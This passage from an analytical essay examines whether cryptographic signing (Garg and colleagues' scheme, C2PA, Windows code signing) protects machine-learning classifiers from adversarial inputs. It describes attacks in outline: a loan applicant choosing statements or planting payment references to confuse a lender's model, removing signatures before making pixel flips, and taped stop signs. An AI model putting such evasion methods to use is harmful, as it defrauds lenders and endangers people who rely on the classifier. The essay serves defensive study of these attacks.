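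Their remedy is to accept documents only from approved websites. A program called an oracle relays Bob's statement from his bank's website and proves to the lender that it came from there. To protect Bob's privacy, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, and the lender sees only the decision. This environment is hardware that isolates a program and certifies which program it ran. The bank does not have to change its website. It could also sign its statements, but it would first have to build a system to do so.

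This proposal resembles the signed task with one fixed key, because a known source vouches for each input and the classifier rejects all others. But it restricts who may supply inputs and sets no limit on how far an input may be from some original. Bob gains nothing by altering a downloaded statement, whether he changes one character or the whole file.

The proposal still gives Bob more freedom than the attacker has in Garg and colleagues' game, because he chooses which genuine statement to submit, while the game's challenger draws the test example at random. Bob might have twelve monthly statements to choose from. If the model misreads 2% of genuine statements in the applicant's favor, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misreads at least one of the twelve in his favor is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

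He can also influence what a genuine statement contains. If his bank prints a reference line for each transfer, he could send himself a small payment with a reference that confuses the model. Allen and colleagues recognize that the bank's transaction system determines what an attacker can do, and that a trusted source can carry manipulated content. A social network, for instance, may faithfully deliver posts that its users wrote to mislead a model. The survey presents the benefit as an intuition and gives no method for measuring an attacker's remaining chance of success.

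### How people sign photographs and programs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signing media files. Under version 2.3, from January 2026, a camera or editing program records statements about a file, such as which device made it and what edits followed. It adds a cryptographic hash of the content and signs the record with a private key. The signed record, called a manifest, can be stored inside the file or separately. Ed25519 is one of the permitted signature schemes.

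The signature usually comes from the maker of the camera or software, not from the photographer, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a specification for adding a named person's own credentials. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities that may certify signers' keys.

Signing is optional, so a file can lack a manifest without having been tampered with. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the origin of such a file as unresolved.

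Code signing for Windows programs is an older use of signed data. A developer gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that is supposed to verify the developer's identity, and signs a hash of the program with the matching private key. Windows warns the user if the signature is missing or invalid, or if the certificate comes from an untrusted issuer.

Unlike a classifier that outputs ⋆, neither system withholds anything when a signature is missing. Someone who opens an unsigned photograph still sees it, and a Windows user who gets a warning still has to decide what to do.

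### Lost and broken signatures

Even without an attack, taking a screenshot of a photograph or converting it to another format can remove its manifest. If the manifest survives, recompressing the image still invalidates the hash, even when the picture looks the same (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). The signed digits have the same weakness, since flipping one pixel causes a rejection.

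If a classifier rejects unsigned files, it will turn away most of what people share, because most tools for making and sharing content don't support signing. If it accepts them, an attacker can remove the signature from a digit, make the 20 flips that fool the model, and submit the result as an unsigned image. In the earlier example, this brings the error rate back to 90%. The proof assumes that an instance without a valid signature always produces ⋆, so it doesn't cover a classifier that accepts unsigned files.

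C2PA lets a signer store a copy of the manifest in a database, so that a verifier can recover it if the file loses the original. The verifier finds the copy using a fingerprint computed from the picture or an invisible watermark in it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends watermarks for this purpose because they survive more kinds of processing than attached data. As with robust signatures, using a marker that tolerates small changes requires deciding which changes count as small. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, attackers can craft content that matches another file's marker, so that the content is linked to that file's history.

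Signed files can also become unverifiable with age. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State. Its signature passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA's specification says trusted timestamps let people validate signatures indefinitely, so the problem may lie more in how the standard is used than in its design.

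A valid signature may also cover less of the file than a reader assumes. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The standard allows such exclusions so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and the tool they used to check it displayed the false location and did not detect the change. Garg and colleagues' theorem requires the signature to cover everything that the model h reads. If a model used this location as an input, an efficient attacker could change it without invalidating the signature.

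These examples show that the failures are possible, but not how common they are.

### Genuine signatures on false content

Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, an Adobe tool reported a valid signature and another tool, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy.

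Even a camera that works as intended will sign misleading pictures. Allen and colleagues describe someone who displays an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photographs it with a signing camera. The resulting file carries valid credentials as a photograph. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software also cannot verify whether the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor. The paper proposes secure hardware between the sensor and the signer, which would stop someone from feeding in false pixels but not from photographing a screen.

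These cases fall outside Garg and colleagues' proof, which relies on the key's holder signing only x. The owner of a signing camera can point it at anything and get a genuine signature on an image of their choice. Allowing for this adds a term to the bound:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ α + Pr[forgery] + Pr[the attacker gets a genuine signature on x′].

Here α is the model's ordinary risk, and "genuine" means that someone made the signature with the real signing key. The last term therefore includes signatures that were replayed, obtained by tricking the signer, or made with a stolen key. Unforgeability makes the middle term negligible but does not bound the last one.

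Attackers exploit this in practice with signed malware. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million malicious Windows files with some form of signature for *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. About 1.3 million were clearly harmful malware, and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware. The table shows how the malware came to be signed.

| Type of signature | Malware files | Certificates |
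|---|---|---|
| Copied from other software, or malformed | 1,092,762 | 15,539 |
| Certificate from an untrusted issuer | 9,872 | 7,989 |
| Trusted certificate, stolen signing key | 7,010 | 238 |
| Trusted certificate obtained under a real developer's identity | 2,933 | 184 |
| Trusted certificate obtained under an invented identity | 1,071 | 114 |
| Trusted certificate, method unknown | 217,469 | 11,261 |

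Files in the first row make up about 82% of the malware. Their signatures typically fail the check because a signature on one program is not valid for another. The last four rows contain 228,206 files, or 17%. Their signatures were made with keys that trusted authorities had certified, so Windows could present the malware as the work of a verified developer.

For about 95% of these trusted certificates, Zhao and colleagues could not determine how the attackers obtained them. They relied mainly on the reasons authorities publish when they revoke a certificate, and most of these certificates had no published reason. The table is therefore weak evidence of whether theft or false identity is more common. It also doesn't measure the share of all signed software that is malicious.

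Zhao and colleagues excluded sophisticated cryptographic attacks, so their study does not show that forgery never happens. They mention one such attack from 2012, when the assumption of unforgeability failed because the makers of the Flame malware exploited a weakness in the hash function MD5 to forge a certificate. Such attacks have become largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013.

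A signature can even help malware avoid inspection. *Certified Malware*, an earlier study of Windows code signing by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, notes that antivirus programs often skip files with valid signatures. A classifier that relaxed its other checks on signed inputs would be vulnerable in the same way.

### Revoking a key

The usual response to a stolen or wrongly issued key is to revoke its certificate. Authorities had revoked only 2,072 (about 18%) of the 11,797 trusted certificates that Zhao and colleagues linked to malware. At the time of the study, 91,346 of the 228,206 files signed with trusted certificates still passed Microsoft's verification tool, which checks for revocation.

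Revocation is difficult partly because the rightful owner may still be using the key. About 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft. The authority has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count. A date that is too late leaves some malware with valid signatures, and one that is too early disables harmless programs.

Attackers also prepare for revocation by obtaining several certificates under similar names. For example, they replace the lowercase "l" in "Apple" with a capital "I", which looks the same. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 groups of certificates that each appeared to belong to a single holder, and 315 cases in which malware used such certificates to evade revocation.

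Garg and colleagues' classifier has no procedure for revoking keys. A leaked signing key exposes only one example if each example has its own key pair, but a thief who steals a fixed key can sign any altered image until the classifier stops accepting the key. An efficient attacker with that key can carry out every attack that, under the theorem, would otherwise require unbounded computation.

### Honest signatures and wrong labels

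The model can still be wrong even if the signer is honest and the key is safe. *Media Integrity and Authentication* states that validated provenance does not prove that content is true. Validated provenance is also no evidence that a classifier will label the content correctly. The term α in the bound above accounts for this possibility by measuring the model's errors on examples drawn from the usual distribution D.

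An attacker who can change the scene in front of a camera can also change the distribution of its signed photographs. Suppose a car's camera signs every photograph it takes, and someone puts strips of tape on a stop sign. The camera accurately photographs the taped stop sign and signs the photograph. If the tape fools the model, the car gets the wrong label from a correctly signed photograph, even though the attacker never altered the file.
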